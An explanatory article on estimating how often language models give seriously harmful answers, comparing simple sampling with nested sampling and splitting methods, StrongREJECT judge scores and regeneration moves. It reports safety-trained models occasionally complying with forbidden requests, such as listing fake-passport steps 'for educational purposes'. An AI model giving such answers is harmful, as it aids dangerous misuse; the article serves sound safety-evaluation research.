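# Estimating the probability of rare harmful AI outputs with nested sampling, and the effect of plateaus in harm scores

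## What is being estimated, and how far simple sampling can go

Nested sampling is a Monte Carlo method, meaning that it estimates quantities by drawing random samples. Astronomers and physicists mostly use it to compare scientific models, but it can also estimate very small probabilities. Starting with a set of samples, the method repeatedly removes the one with the lowest score, replaces it with a new sample that scores higher, and tracks how much probability remains above the removed sample's score. After enough steps, the remaining samples have scores so high that plain random sampling would almost never produce them.

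Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, and the models usually do, so a seriously harmful answer to a given request may come up once in a thousand tries or once in a billion. Nested sampling seems well suited to estimating such probabilities, but it needs scores that distinguish one sample from another, and the programs that grade outputs for harm tend to give nearly all of them the same score. These plateaus of equal scores bias the usual nested-sampling estimate, and a wide plateau leaves the method no score differences to guide it toward harmful outputs. How much this matters depends on which probability we want to estimate and how well we can estimate it by simply drawing outputs and counting the harmful ones.

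### One probability, two versions

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software normally picks the next token at random in those proportions. Ask the same question twice and two different answers may come back. Call the set of outputs that count as harmful the event. The quantity to estimate is then

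p = the probability that an output, drawn from the model in reply to a given prompt, falls in the event.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) call this the query-risk of the prompt in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use the same definition in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. The prompt stays fixed, and all the randomness comes from decoding, the step that turns the model's probabilities into text.

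The randomness can instead come from the prompt. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of token, to 0. The software then always takes the most probable token (greedy or argmax decoding), so a given prompt always gets the same reply. They draw the prompt at random from a specified distribution, and p is the share of prompts in that distribution for which the next token is a particular target token. Parulekar and Liu (2026) also work with this version in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*.

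Sampling random answers to a fixed prompt and sampling random prompts are mathematically the same problem. Asked about random decoding at a talk, Hilton (2025, *Low probability estimation*) answered that one can imagine some random bits alongside the input, and that this would be more or less equivalent. The prompt and the bits together then determine the answer. With a fixed prompt, p is how often someone who keeps asking the same thing gets a harmful reply, whereas with random prompts it is how often harm occurs across a population of requests, and so depends on the population chosen.

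### Judges, harm scores and plateaus

A million outputs are too many for people to read, so a program called a judge gives each one a harm score. Outputs that score at or above some threshold count as harmful, and together they make up the event.

Angell and colleagues score outputs with a judge from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 forbidden requests in six categories such as violence, disinformation and illegal goods. The benchmark's developers, Souly, Lu and colleagues, built the judge by fine-tuning Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google (*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, 2024). The judge reads the request and the reply and outputs a single token, a grade from 1 to 5. A 1 means the reply refuses or is useless to the person asking, 2 to 4 mean partial help, and 5 means the most help a competent model could give. Rescaling turns the grades into scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1,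 with no values in between. Angell and colleagues count an output as harmful if it scores 0.75 or more. In one of their examples, a request for instructions for a fake passport, a flat refusal from the model Llama-3.1-8B scores 0, while a reply that warns about the law and then lists the general steps "for educational purposes" scores 0.75.

Suppose that for some prompt the scores come up with these (invented) probabilities:

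| Harm score | Probability of exactly this score | Probability of a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9989 | 0.0011 |
| 0.25 | 0.0007 | 0.0004 |
| 0.5 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.75 | 0.00008 | 0.00002 |
| 1 | 0.00002 | 0 |

The event covers the last two rows, so p = 0.0001 (10⁻⁴), and the log-probability, ln p, is about −9.2. The outputs that share a score form a level set, and the outputs above that score form the super-level set. The right-hand column gives the probability of the super-level set. A plateau is a score whose level set has a probability above zero.

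Strictly speaking, every score a language model can reach is a plateau, because each possible output has some probability. But a particular answer of a few hundred tokens is usually so improbable that a score that gave every answer a different value would behave as if it had no plateaus. The StrongREJECT judge is at the other extreme. In the example, 99.89% of the probability lies on the score 0, which the judge gives to curt refusals, long and wavering refusals, and pages of nonsense.

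The benchmark's second judge is a large general-purpose model given a written rubric. Its score is the average of two five-point ratings, for how specific and how convincing the reply is, or 0 if the reply is a refusal. This allows nine values instead of five, but it doesn't distinguish between refusals, which all still score 0.

### Counting hits

The obvious way to estimate p is to draw N outputs from the model, have the judge score them, and divide the number of hits (outputs in the event) by N. This is called simple sampling, or naive Monte Carlo. Plateaus don't affect it, because it uses only whether each score reaches the threshold.

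The estimate is correct on average. Each output is a hit with probability p, independently of the others, so the estimate has variance p(1 − p)/N. The relative error is the standard deviation divided by p:

√(p(1 − p)/N) / p = √((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np) when p is small.

Np is the expected number of hits. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 hits however rare the event is, but the rarer the event, the more outputs one must draw to get them. For p = 10⁻⁶, that means 10⁸ outputs. At 200 tokens each, the model would have to write 20 billion tokens for one prompt, and the judge would have to read them. Doing the same for all 313 StrongREJECT requests would take about 31 billion outputs.

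Fewer samples are enough if a larger error is acceptable. Liu and colleagues estimate that a probability around 10⁻⁵ needs on the order of 10⁶ samples, which would give about ten hits and a relative error of about 32%. Wu and Hilton wanted true values to test their methods against, so they ran 2³² random prompts (a little over four billion) from each of eight distributions through each of three tiny models. Even with that many prompts, a token with probability 10⁻⁹ should come up only about four times, for a relative error near 50%. Sampling on this scale was feasible because the models had one to four layers and had to produce only a single token per prompt.

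More often there are no hits at all. The estimate is then zero, which nobody should believe, but the run still puts a ceiling on p. If the true probability is p, the chance of N clean outputs in a row is (1 − p)ᴺ. Values of p that make this chance smaller than 5% are hard to square with the clean run, and setting (1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N.

Doctors know this 95% upper bound as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who have not yet seen a certain complication and may conclude that it never happens.

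According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a model that produces a harmful output on one prompt in a thousand will produce none in a 313-prompt run 73.1% of the time. Bringing that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts. The largest of the eight test suites the paper reviews has 2,100, and a run on it with no harmful outputs shows only that the rate is probably under 0.14%. Showing that p is below 10⁻⁶ would take three million outputs, none of them harmful. The same problem arises outside AI. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces the point that very small failure probabilities take very many trials to demonstrate back to work from 1993.

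A sample with no harmful outputs also gives no useful lower bound on p. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the Clopper–Pearson interval, the standard exact interval for a proportion, to harmful outputs, and the lower end of that interval is zero when the sample contains none. After 10,000 clean outputs, p might therefore be 10⁻⁴, 10⁻¹⁰ or zero. Wu and Hilton note that once p is well below 1/N, the sample mean is almost always 0, so it cannot be used to distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰.

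### Why errors are ratios

That comparison only makes sense if the difference between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻²⁰ matters, and on an ordinary scale the difference is negligible. An estimator that always returned zero would be off by less than a millionth on every event rarer than one in a million, so it would score very well on squared error.

People want to know how many harmful outputs to expect, which is p times the number of outputs. If the estimate of p is ten times too low, so is the expected number of incidents. The natural measure of error is therefore the ratio of the estimate to the true value, or equivalently the difference between their logarithms. A 10% error is a difference of about 0.1 in the natural logarithm, and a factor of ten is 2.3, whatever the value of p. For single requests to safety-trained models, Angell and colleagues report estimates from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.45. They obtained the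 smallest by importance sampling, which draws outputs from a deliberately unsafe copy of the model and reweights them.

Wu and Hilton score their estimators with the Itakura–Saito loss, which for a true probability p and an estimate q is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss depends only on the ratio of the estimated probability to the true one, and it penalizes underestimates more heavily. An estimate ten times too low gives a loss of about 6.7, compared with about 1.4 for one ten times too high. This asymmetry seems appropriate for safety work, where a missed danger is usually worse than a false alarm, though Parulekar and Liu point out that false alarms also waste auditing effort.

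Every measure of this sort breaks down when the estimate is exactly zero, because the ratio becomes infinite and the logarithm is undefined. Wu and Hilton avoid this by adjusting each method's outputs with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that the true probabilities are unknown outside an experiment, since they are what one is trying to estimate. Their own loss adds a small constant that keeps the penalty for a zero large but finite, and a parameter that sets how much more it penalizes underestimates than overestimates. This loss can be used to compare methods that sometimes return zero, although the zeros themselves are no more informative than before.

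### Asking the same question 10,000 times

For some models and requests, harmful outputs are common enough to count. Angell and colleagues took the 313 StrongREJECT requests as they stand, without any jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safety training), and put them to five open models that had been through safety training. They first took one greedy answer per request, then drew 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1.0. The figures are the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer:

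| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, the number of requests rises from one to 56. The ranking of the models can also change. Llama-3.1-8B looks safer than Qwen2.5-7B on small samples but less safe after about 1,000 samples per request.

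The right-hand column counts requests that drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples, so 74.0% is compatible with a model that refuses nearly every time. Some of the rise also comes from switching from greedy decoding to sampling. A request that draws a harmful answer in three samples out of ten can still have a harmless greedy answer, and finding a harmful one would take a handful of samples, not thousands. The judge also has 10,000 chances per request to mislabel a harmless answer as harmful. Still, for all five models, the number of requests with a harmful answer keeps growing as the samples accumulate, as expected if many requests have a small but nonzero p.

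The limits worked out above also apply to this experiment. A request with p = 10⁻³ should give ten hits in 10,000 samples, and the exact 95% interval around ten hits runs from about 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³, almost a factor of four. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their brute-force figures are less reliable for the rarest cases. For the 82% of requests on which Olmo-3-7B produced nothing harmful, 10,000 samples show only that each p is probably below 3 × 10⁻⁴.

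Whether that is reassuring depends on how often people make harmful requests. Liu and colleagues cite a figure of over 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. Most are nothing like a StrongREJECT request, so a p measured on one harmful prompt does not apply to all of them. But suppose one message in a million makes a particular dangerous request, which is about 2,500 a day. If p for that request is 10⁻⁴, someone gets a harmful answer every four days on average. If p is 10⁻⁶, it takes more than a year. A run of 10,000 samples with no harmful answers is consistent with either rate, and also with a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, which would produce about three harmful answers every four days.

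More computing power extends this limit only slowly, since estimating the probability of an event ten times rarer requires ten times as many outputs. Simple sampling also ignores most of the information in the judge's scores. It counts an output that scores 0.5 as zero, the same as a flat refusal, whereas nested sampling uses these scores to move gradually toward the event.

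## How nested sampling computes a log-probability

Nested sampling comes from Bayesian statistics, where a model has a prior and a likelihood. The prior is a probability distribution over the possible values of the model's unknown parameters, and the likelihood measures how well each set of values fits the data. The average of the likelihood over the prior is called the model's evidence, and the data favour the model with higher evidence. Drawing parameter values at random from the prior is a poor way to compute this average, because the values that fit well usually occupy a tiny fraction of the prior.

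*Nested Sampling for General Bayesian Computation* (Skilling, 2006) expanded on a first account from 2004. The idea is to sort the parameter values by likelihood. Skilling illustrates this with a grid of sixteen equally probable cells with likelihoods between 0 and 30. Three cells have a likelihood above 23, so the probability of exceeding 23 is 3/16. Given this probability for every likelihood value, one can compute the evidence as a sum over a single variable, however many parameters the model has. Real problems have far too many parameter values to sort, so nested sampling estimates the probabilities instead.

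To estimate the probability of a harmful output, a language model's distribution over outputs replaces the prior, and the harm score replaces the likelihood. The remaining probability, X, is then the probability that an output exceeds a given score, and p is the value of X at the threshold that defines the event. Estimating p therefore requires only the part of nested sampling that tracks X, not the calculation of the evidence.

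### The algorithm

Take a fixed prompt, a threshold for harm, and a harm score fine enough that outputs practically never tie. The algorithm has four steps.

1. Draw n outputs from the model and score them. These are the live points.
2. Find the live point with the lowest score. If that score has reached the threshold, stop.
3. Otherwise remove the point, which becomes a dead point, and add one to the count K of removals.
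4. Draw a replacement from the model's own distribution, subject to its scoring above the point just removed. Go back to step 2.

When the run stops, every live point lies in the event, and the estimate of p is roughly e^(−K/n).

Suppose the event is a score of 0.9 or more, and four live points score 0.15, 0.32, 0.41 and 0.66. The algorithm removes the point at 0.15 and draws a replacement that must score above 0.15. If the replacement scores 0.28, it is now the lowest point, so the algorithm removes it next and draws another that must score above 0.28. If it takes twenty removals for all four live points to score 0.9 or more, the estimate is e^(−20/4) = e⁻⁵, or about 0.0067.

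Each step needs only one new output because the other n − 1 live points already score above the new level. Most of the practical difficulty is in drawing that output. The usual method is to copy a surviving live point and change the copy at random several times, rejecting any change that lowers its score to the level or below.

A run that estimates a harm probability ends at a fixed threshold. When the goal is the evidence instead, no stopping point is safe, because a tiny region of enormous likelihood may always lie further up. Skilling therefore had to leave the decision to the user's judgment. If a run doesn't reach the harm threshold, perhaps because the model never produces such an output, the count still gives an upper bound on p. The event lies above the current level, so p can be no larger than X. For example, if a run with 1,000 live points has made 23,000 removals without reaching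 the event, the estimated bound on p is about 10⁻¹⁰. The rule of three would require 30 billion clean outputs to give the same bound.

### How much each removal shrinks the remaining probability

The estimate e^(−K/n) doesn't contain the harm scores. To see why a count of removals is enough, let U be the remaining probability at a random output's score, meaning the chance that another random output would score higher. An output has a 10% chance of being in the top 10%, so U is at most 0.1 with probability 0.1. In general, U is at most u with probability u, so U is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

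This depends on the assumption of no plateaus. With the StrongREJECT grades in the earlier example, U could take only five values, and every refusal would have U = 0.0011.

With n live points there are n independent uniform values, and the lowest-scoring point has the largest of them. Call it t. All n values have to be at most t for the largest to be, so

P(largest ≤ t) = tⁿ,

which gives the density n tⁿ⁻¹. This is the Beta(n, 1) distribution, and its mean is n/(n + 1). When the algorithm removes the lowest point and raises the level to its score, the remaining probability falls from 1 to t.

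The logarithm of t is simpler to work with. For any s > 0,

P(−ln t > s) = P(t < e^(−s)) = e^(−ns).

So −ln t has an exponential distribution with mean 1/n and standard deviation 1/n. On average, each removal lowers ln X by 1/n.

The same reasoning applies to every later step. Once the level has risen to X₁, the n − 1 survivors have U-values spread uniformly between 0 and X₁, and so does the replacement, because the algorithm draws it from the same distribution under the same constraint. The next removal multiplies X₁ by a fresh Beta(n, 1) variable, independent of the last one. After K removals,

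X = t₁ × t₂ × … × t_K.

Latz, Schneider and Wacker (2023), in *Nested Sampling for Uncertainty Quantification and Rare Event Estimation*, prove this step by step for scores without plateaus.

U depends only on how outputs rank, so any rescaling of the harm score that preserves their order leaves the run unchanged. The scores therefore don't need to be calibrated. A judge whose scores bunch up near zero and then jump to a million would work as well as one with evenly spaced scores, if both ranked the outputs in the same order. But the judge must rank harmless outputs against each other, because a run spends nearly all its steps among them.

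### From a count to an estimate

The K logarithms are independent, so their means and variances add. After K removals,

ln X ≈ −K/n, with standard deviation √K / n.

The run reaches the event when ln X gets down to ln p, which takes about n|ln p| removals. Putting this value in for K gives the standard error of the estimated log-probability:

√(|ln p| / n).

For p = 10⁻⁶ and n = 1,000, |ln p| is 13.8 and the error is 0.12. The error grows very slowly as the event becomes rarer. Going from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² doubles |ln p|, which multiplies the error by √2. The relative error of simple sampling with a fixed number of outputs would rise a thousandfold over the same range.

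Guyader, Hengartner and Matzner-Løber (2011), in *Simulation and Estimation of Extreme Quantiles and Extreme Probabilities*, derive the exact distribution of the number of removals. If −ln X is treated as time, the gaps between removals are independent and exponentially distributed with mean 1/n. The removals therefore form a Poisson process, the standard model for events that occur at random at a constant rate, here n per unit of time. The level reaches the threshold at time |ln p|, so the number of removals up to then has a Poisson distribution with mean and variance both equal to n|ln p|.

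With a single live point, one could start from a random output, repeatedly draw another that scores higher, and expect to reach a one-in-a-million event in about 14 draws, compared with an average of a million draws for simple sampling. So few draws suffice only because each one is sampled from the part of the distribution that scores above the current output.

The Poisson distribution also leads to a slightly better estimate than e^(−K/n). If K is Poisson with mean λ, the average of sᴷ is e^(−λ(1 − s)) for any number s. Setting λ = n|ln p| and s = 1 − 1/n gives e^(−|ln p|), which is p. The estimate

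(1 − 1/n)ᴷ

is therefore correct on average for any number of live points above one. Its variance is p²(p^(−1/n) − 1), so for large n its relative error is close to √(|ln p|/n). Walter (2014), in *Point Process-based Monte Carlo estimation*, shows that no other unbiased estimate based on the count has a smaller variance.

By comparison, e^(−K/n) is too high on average, by a relative amount of about |ln p|/(2n). In the example this bias is 0.7%, which is small next to an error of 12%, but it becomes large with very few live points. For n = 5 and p = 10⁻⁹, the average of e^(−K/n) over many runs is about seven times p, because a few runs that finish early give very large estimates. On the logarithmic scale, however, −K/n is the unbiased estimate of ln p. No single estimate can be unbiased on both scales, but with a reasonable number of live points the choice between them makes little difference.

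For large n, Guyader and colleagues get an approximate 95% interval by dividing and multiplying the estimate by e^(2√(|ln p|/n)). An estimate of 10⁻⁶ from 1,000 live points would have an interval from about 0.8 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁶.

### What a one-in-a-million event costs

The example takes about 13,800 removals, and each requires a replacement. Suppose each replacement takes 20 moves. A move is one attempted change to a copied output. If each move produces an output for the judge to score, the run uses about 280,000 outputs, including the 1,000 at the start.

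By the formula 1/√(Np), simple sampling needs about 7 × 10⁷ outputs to match an error of 0.12, some 260 times as many. At 200 tokens per output, the difference is between 55 million tokens and 14 billion. The same calculation for other probabilities, again with 1,000 live points and 20 moves, gives:

| p | Removals | Error in ln p | Outputs, nested sampling | Outputs, simple sampling at equal error |
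|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 6,900 | 0.083 | 139,000 | 145,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 9,200 | 0.096 | 185,000 | 1.1 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 13,800 | 0.118 | 277,000 | 72 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 20,700 | 0.144 | 415,000 | 48 billion |
| 10⁻¹² | 27,600 | 0.166 | 554,000 | 36 trillion |

If T is the number of moves per replacement, nested sampling needs about T(ln p)² outputs for every 1/p outputs that simple sampling needs. At 20 moves per replacement, the two methods need about the same number of outputs when p is near 10⁻³, as Walter (2014) also calculates in *Moving Particles*. For requests that draw a harmful answer more often than that, simple sampling needs fewer outputs and is easier.

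All of these figures assume that each replacement is drawn exactly from the model's distribution above the current level, independently of the live points already there. Guyader and colleagues call this the idealized algorithm and say that such exact draws are impossible in general. Skilling also leaves out the errors that imperfect draws would cause. The standard error √(|ln p|/n) covers only the randomness in a perfect run, so it can be just as small when bad replacements have made the estimate badly wrong.

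Skilling illustrates the danger with a likelihood that has a broad hill and a very narrow spike in 20 dimensions. If the spike stands on top of the hill, live points climbing the hill run into it. If the spike stands off to one side, the hill holds e³⁵ times as much of the remaining probability as the spike does at the level where the two separate. A perfect sampler would still find the spike once the level had risen above the top of the hill. But if new live points are made by copying existing ones, they would almost certainly all be on the hill by then, with no way to reach the spike. A language model might have a similar rare route to a harmful answer, starting from outputs that the judge does not identify as the beginning of one.

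The figure of 20 moves also comes from a favourable setting. Guyader and colleagues used it for Gaussian random vectors, where a small random nudge produces another plausible vector. They call this case extremely regular and expect others to go less smoothly. Twenty alterations may not be enough to turn one piece of text into an independent one.

### Tests on problems without large plateaus

Guyader and colleagues tested the algorithm on digital watermarks, hidden marks that let a disc player recognise copied films. A player should almost never mistake an unmarked file for a marked one. In 1997 an industry group asked for at most one such false alarm in 400 hours, or about 7 × 10⁻⁶ per decision. For a simple detector in 20 dimensions, an exact formula gives a false-alarm probability of 4.7 × 10⁻¹¹ at the threshold they chose. They ran the algorithm 100 times with each of several numbers of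 live points, and the spread of the estimates agreed with the theory even with only ten. With 100 live points, the theoretical error in ln p is 0.49, which is a factor of about 1.6 either way in p. Twenty moves per replacement were enough in this test to make the idealized formulas accurate.

Latz and colleagues tried the method on a wider range of problems. The simplest was estimating the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds 6, which is about 10⁻⁹ (ln p = −20.74). They used the variable itself as the score and made 200 independent runs with 5, 15 or 50 live points. Even with 50 live points, the error formula gives an error of 0.64 in ln p, or almost a factor of two in p. This accuracy is modest, but such a run makes only about 1,040 removals, while a billion simple samples would contain on average one value above 6.

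They also estimated the probability that a Cauchy variable exceeds 100, using up to 500 live points. The Cauchy distribution's tails are so heavy that it has no mean, which makes many methods based on averages unreliable. Nested sampling uses only ranks, so the heavy tail doesn't affect the number of removals. The test is easy for a rare-event method, because the event occurs about three times in a thousand (ln p = −5.75).

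In another problem, the random object is a whole path, which makes it a little more like a piece of text. A particle starts at position 2, in one of two wells of an energy landscape, and random kicks move it for ten units of time. The event is reaching −1.5, close to the bottom of the other well at −2. Most paths never leave the first well. Latz and colleagues scored each path by the furthest point it reached toward the second well, so among paths that missed the event, one that nearly crossed scored higher than one that barely moved. They made 25 runs with 10 live points and 25 with 100. Using 100 live points reduced the spread of the estimates and required more iterations, as expected from the formulas.

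Latz and colleagues' engineering example is a beam fixed at one end with a load on the other. Small random flaws make the beam more flexible. A flawless beam sinks by 0.417 at the loaded end, and the event occurs when a beam sinks by more than 0.55. They compared 20 runs with a brute-force simulation of at least 100 million beams. This problem has a plateau because every flawless beam sinks by exactly the same amount, but at the flaw rate they chose, only about 0.7% of beams are flawless, too few to disturb the estimate noticeably. They conclude that the method is efficient and effective across their test problems. In all of these problems, the score was a smooth or nearly smooth physical quantity that measured progress toward the event, and the researchers knew in advance which quantity to use.

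Computing p-values in particle physics is a more computationally demanding test of nested sampling. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce data at least as extreme as the data observed, and physicists usually want it below about 10⁻⁷ before they announce a discovery. Fowlie, Hoof and Handley (2021), in *Nested sampling for frequentist computation*, compute it by using simulated datasets in place of the outputs and the test statistic, which measures how extreme a dataset is, in place of the score.

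One of their examples is a simplified version of the search for the Higgs boson, with event counts in 30 bins. PolyChord, an established nested-sampling program, needed about 3 million evaluations of the test statistic to reach a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ (6.5 standard deviations). Another program, MultiNest, needed about 35 million. Simple sampling would have needed about 10¹¹ for similar accuracy. PolyChord took 300 processor-hours, while simple sampling would have taken an estimated 9.2 million.

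In a related test, simple sampling provided a direct check on nested sampling. Simple sampling with 820 million simulated datasets gave a p-value of (8.4 ± 1.0) × 10⁻⁸, and six PolyChord runs, averaging 1.3 million evaluations each, gave (6.6 ± 1.1) × 10⁻⁸. The two agree within their errors. The standard textbook approximation gives 28.7 × 10⁻⁸, more than three times too high.

The Higgs figures also show roughly how many evaluations constrained sampling can take in practice. Fowlie and colleagues put the error at about 0.2 in the base-10 logarithm of p. By the formulas above, that corresponds to roughly 110 live points and 2,700 removals, so PolyChord used about 1,100 evaluations for each replacement. If a language model needed as many outputs per replacement, the one-in-a-million example would take 15 million outputs instead of 280,000. That is still only about a fifth as many as simple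 sampling needs, but the break-even point would fall from 10⁻³ to about 6 × 10⁻⁶. How much nested sampling saves therefore depends heavily on how many moves it takes to draw a new output above the level.

### Splitting methods

Researchers who study rare events arrived at nearly the same algorithm through splitting methods, which date from the 1950s and express a small probability as a product of larger ones. If half of all outputs score above a first level, half of those score above a second, and so on, then the probability of scoring above the twentieth level is 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. At each level, the algorithm discards the samples that fall short and replaces them with new ones above the level, usually altered copies of the remaining samples.

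Au and Beck introduced subset simulation, a method of this type, in engineering in 2001. According to Guyader and colleagues, its inventors did not connect it with splitting, so rare-event specialists overlooked it. Adaptive multilevel splitting chooses each level during the run, for example at the median score of the current samples, so that a fixed fraction falls below it. Nested sampling, seen as a splitting method, discards one sample out of n at each level. Rare-event researchers know this version as the last particle algorithm, and Walter used point processes to put it and nested sampling in a common framework.

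The fraction discarded affects both the error and the cost. If each level keeps a share r of the samples, reaching p takes ln p / ln r levels, and each level adds (1 − r)/(rn) to the relative variance. For the same n, keeping half at each level gives a variance about 44% larger than removing one sample at a time, but it also takes about 28% fewer replacements. From Walter's cost formula in *Moving Particles*, the number of outputs needed for a given error, relative to one-at-a-time removal, is

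(1 − r)² / (r (ln r)²).

This ratio is 1.04 when each level keeps half of the samples and 1.53 when it keeps a tenth. Guyader and colleagues compared their algorithm with a version that keeps three quarters, for which the ratio is 1.007. Removing one sample at a time is therefore the most efficient choice, but the advantage is small unless the alternative discards most of its samples at once.

Earlier work had found that choosing levels from the samples themselves biases the estimate by an amount of order 1/n. This bias is avoidable even when each step discards several samples. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithms in an Idealized Case*, proved that removing k of n samples per step gives an unbiased estimate for every k, provided that the replacements are exact draws.

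Running time is a stronger reason to discard many samples at once. Language models run most efficiently when they generate many outputs in parallel, and an algorithm that replaces one output at a time benefits little from this. In the one-in-a-million example, replacing one output at a time takes 13,800 replacements in sequence, whereas keeping half the samples at each level takes about 20 rounds, each with 500 replacements that the model can generate in parallel.

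Independent runs are another way around the problem. Skilling showed that several runs, merged in order of score, behave like a single run with all their live points combined, so one hundred runs with ten live points each should be as accurate as one run with a thousand. Each would take about 138 replacements on average, and the slowest perhaps 170. Walter tried different ways of dividing 1,000 points among runs and got almost the same estimates as long as each run had at least ten. With fewer, a run has too few surviving points to copy from, so its replacements are no longer close to independent.

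## Drawing new outputs above a given score

These savings depend on being able to draw a new output from the model's own distribution, subject to its scoring above the current level. The simplest method is rejection, which means drawing outputs until one scores high enough and discarding the rest. The output that passes has exactly the right distribution, but when the remaining probability is X, getting one takes 1/X draws on average. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B write test files for a database program under strict formatting rules. Only two of 500 files followed the rules, so each usable file took about 250 draws.

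Over a whole run with n live points, nested sampling by rejection takes about n/p draws, because the number of draws needed for each replacement grows from 1 to 1/p as the level rises. Simple sampling reaches the same accuracy with n/(p|ln p|) draws. For a one-in-a-million event and 1,000 live points, nested sampling by rejection would need a billion draws, 14 times the 72 million that simple sampling needs.

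Altering copies of the surviving live points takes less computation, but it is harder to make small changes to text than to a vector of numbers. Swapping a word at random usually gives a sentence that the model would almost never write, but the new output has to follow the model's distribution.

### The regeneration move

One kind of move uses the model itself to make the change:

1. Copy a live output chosen at random.
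2. Cut it at a random position and keep the part before the cut.
3. Let the model write the rest again from there.
4. Score the result. If it scores above the level, it replaces the copy. If not, the copy stays as it was.

After a fixed number of such moves, the copy takes the place of the point that the algorithm removed.

Suppose the level is 0.30 and the copied output has 200 tokens and a score of 0.41. The output is cut after token 120, the model writes a new ending, and the score falls to 0.36. The move still succeeds because the new score only has to be above the level. The next cut comes after token 40, and this time the model writes a flat refusal that scores 0.12. That is below the level, so the output reverts to the version that scored 0.36.

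Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, took this move from transition path sampling, a technique for simulating the paths of molecules. To see why it preserves the model's distribution, let every output have L tokens. Take two outputs above the level, x and y, that share an opening a and then continue differently, x with r and y with s. The model writes x with probability P(a)P(r|a). To get from x to y, the cut must fall right after a, which has probability 1/L, and the model must then write s, which has probability P(s|a). Multiplying these gives the rate of traffic in each direction:

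from x to y: P(a)P(r|a) × (1/L) × P(s|a)

from y to x: P(a)P(s|a) × (1/L) × P(r|a)

The two products are equal, so if a population of outputs already follows the model's distribution above the level, as many outputs move from x to y as from y to x. This property, called detailed balance, keeps the distribution unchanged. The calculation does not use the token probabilities, so the move works with any model that can continue a given opening.

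Real outputs differ in length, and then the traffic no longer balances. The chance of a cut right after a is 1/L for the old output's length in one direction and for the new output's length in the other, so moves from short outputs to long ones are too frequent. Dorman and colleagues derive the correction. A new output that scores above the level replaces the old one only with probability

min(1, old length / new length).

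A move from a 100-token answer to a 400-token one is therefore accepted one time in four, while a move to a shorter answer is always accepted. Without this factor, the moves would converge to a distribution that overrepresents long outputs in proportion to their length. If long answers also tend to score higher than curt refusals, the estimate of p would be too high. Another way to correct this bias is to pad every output with blanks to the same maximum length and do nothing when the cut falls among the blanks.

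The cut must sometimes fall before the first token. In the version Dorman and colleagues write out, the cut always leaves at least one token in place, so no number of moves can change an output's first token. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues prove that their sampler, which uses a similar move, converges to the right distribution if it has some chance of starting again from an empty output.

### When the first words decide the outcome

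Regenerating a response from its first word matters for harmful requests because a model's first few words often determine whether it refuses. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that a model's internal activations very early in generation predict whether the finished response will be safe. They avoid the need to restart by splitting partial answers as the model writes them, instead of revising finished ones.

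Suppose the first five tokens of a 200-token answer determine whether it is harmful. A random cut falls among them on average once in 40 moves, so a series of 20 moves has only about a 40% chance of including such a cut. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) describes the same problem in sampling solutions to reasoning problems, where the approach of a proof may be set near the beginning and a uniformly random cut rarely falls that early.

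Cutting the output early enough to reopen the decision is also unlikely to produce one that passes. The cut discards nearly everything that gave the output its high score, and the new text is close to a fresh draw, which passes with probability near X. When X is 10⁻⁴, about one fresh start in 10,000 succeeds. Dorman and colleagues give both reasons for expecting strongly correlated samples, above all in the opening tokens. The live points can end up sharing a few inherited openings, with many different endings.

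*Cutting at Decision Points* proposes cutting more often where the model could plausibly continue in more than one way. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues include a similar option that favours positions where the model is uncertain. The acceptance factor then becomes the chance of choosing that cut in the new output divided by the chance of choosing it in the old one. Cutting at these positions resamples early decisions more often, but the new opening still leads to a refusal nearly every time. Dorman and colleagues suggest infilling models, which write a passage to fit the text on both sides of a gap. Such a model could change an opening and keep the ending, though the acceptance rule would then need the original model's token probabilities.

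Changing one token at a time can be a slow way to move away from the starting text. *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (2026) analyses this kind of move for models that fill in blanks. At high temperature, where each token depends only weakly on the others, a text of n tokens becomes nearly independent of its starting point after roughly n log n steps, but at low temperature this can take exponentially long. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, warn of exponential times for long texts in general, and lengthen their texts in stages so that each stage starts from a reasonable sample of the one before. The rising level in nested sampling helps in a similar way, because every series of moves starts from an output that already passes.

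### Which way the errors go

If replacements score too high overall, the level reaches the threshold after too few removals, and the estimate of p is too high. Replacements that score too low have the opposite effect.

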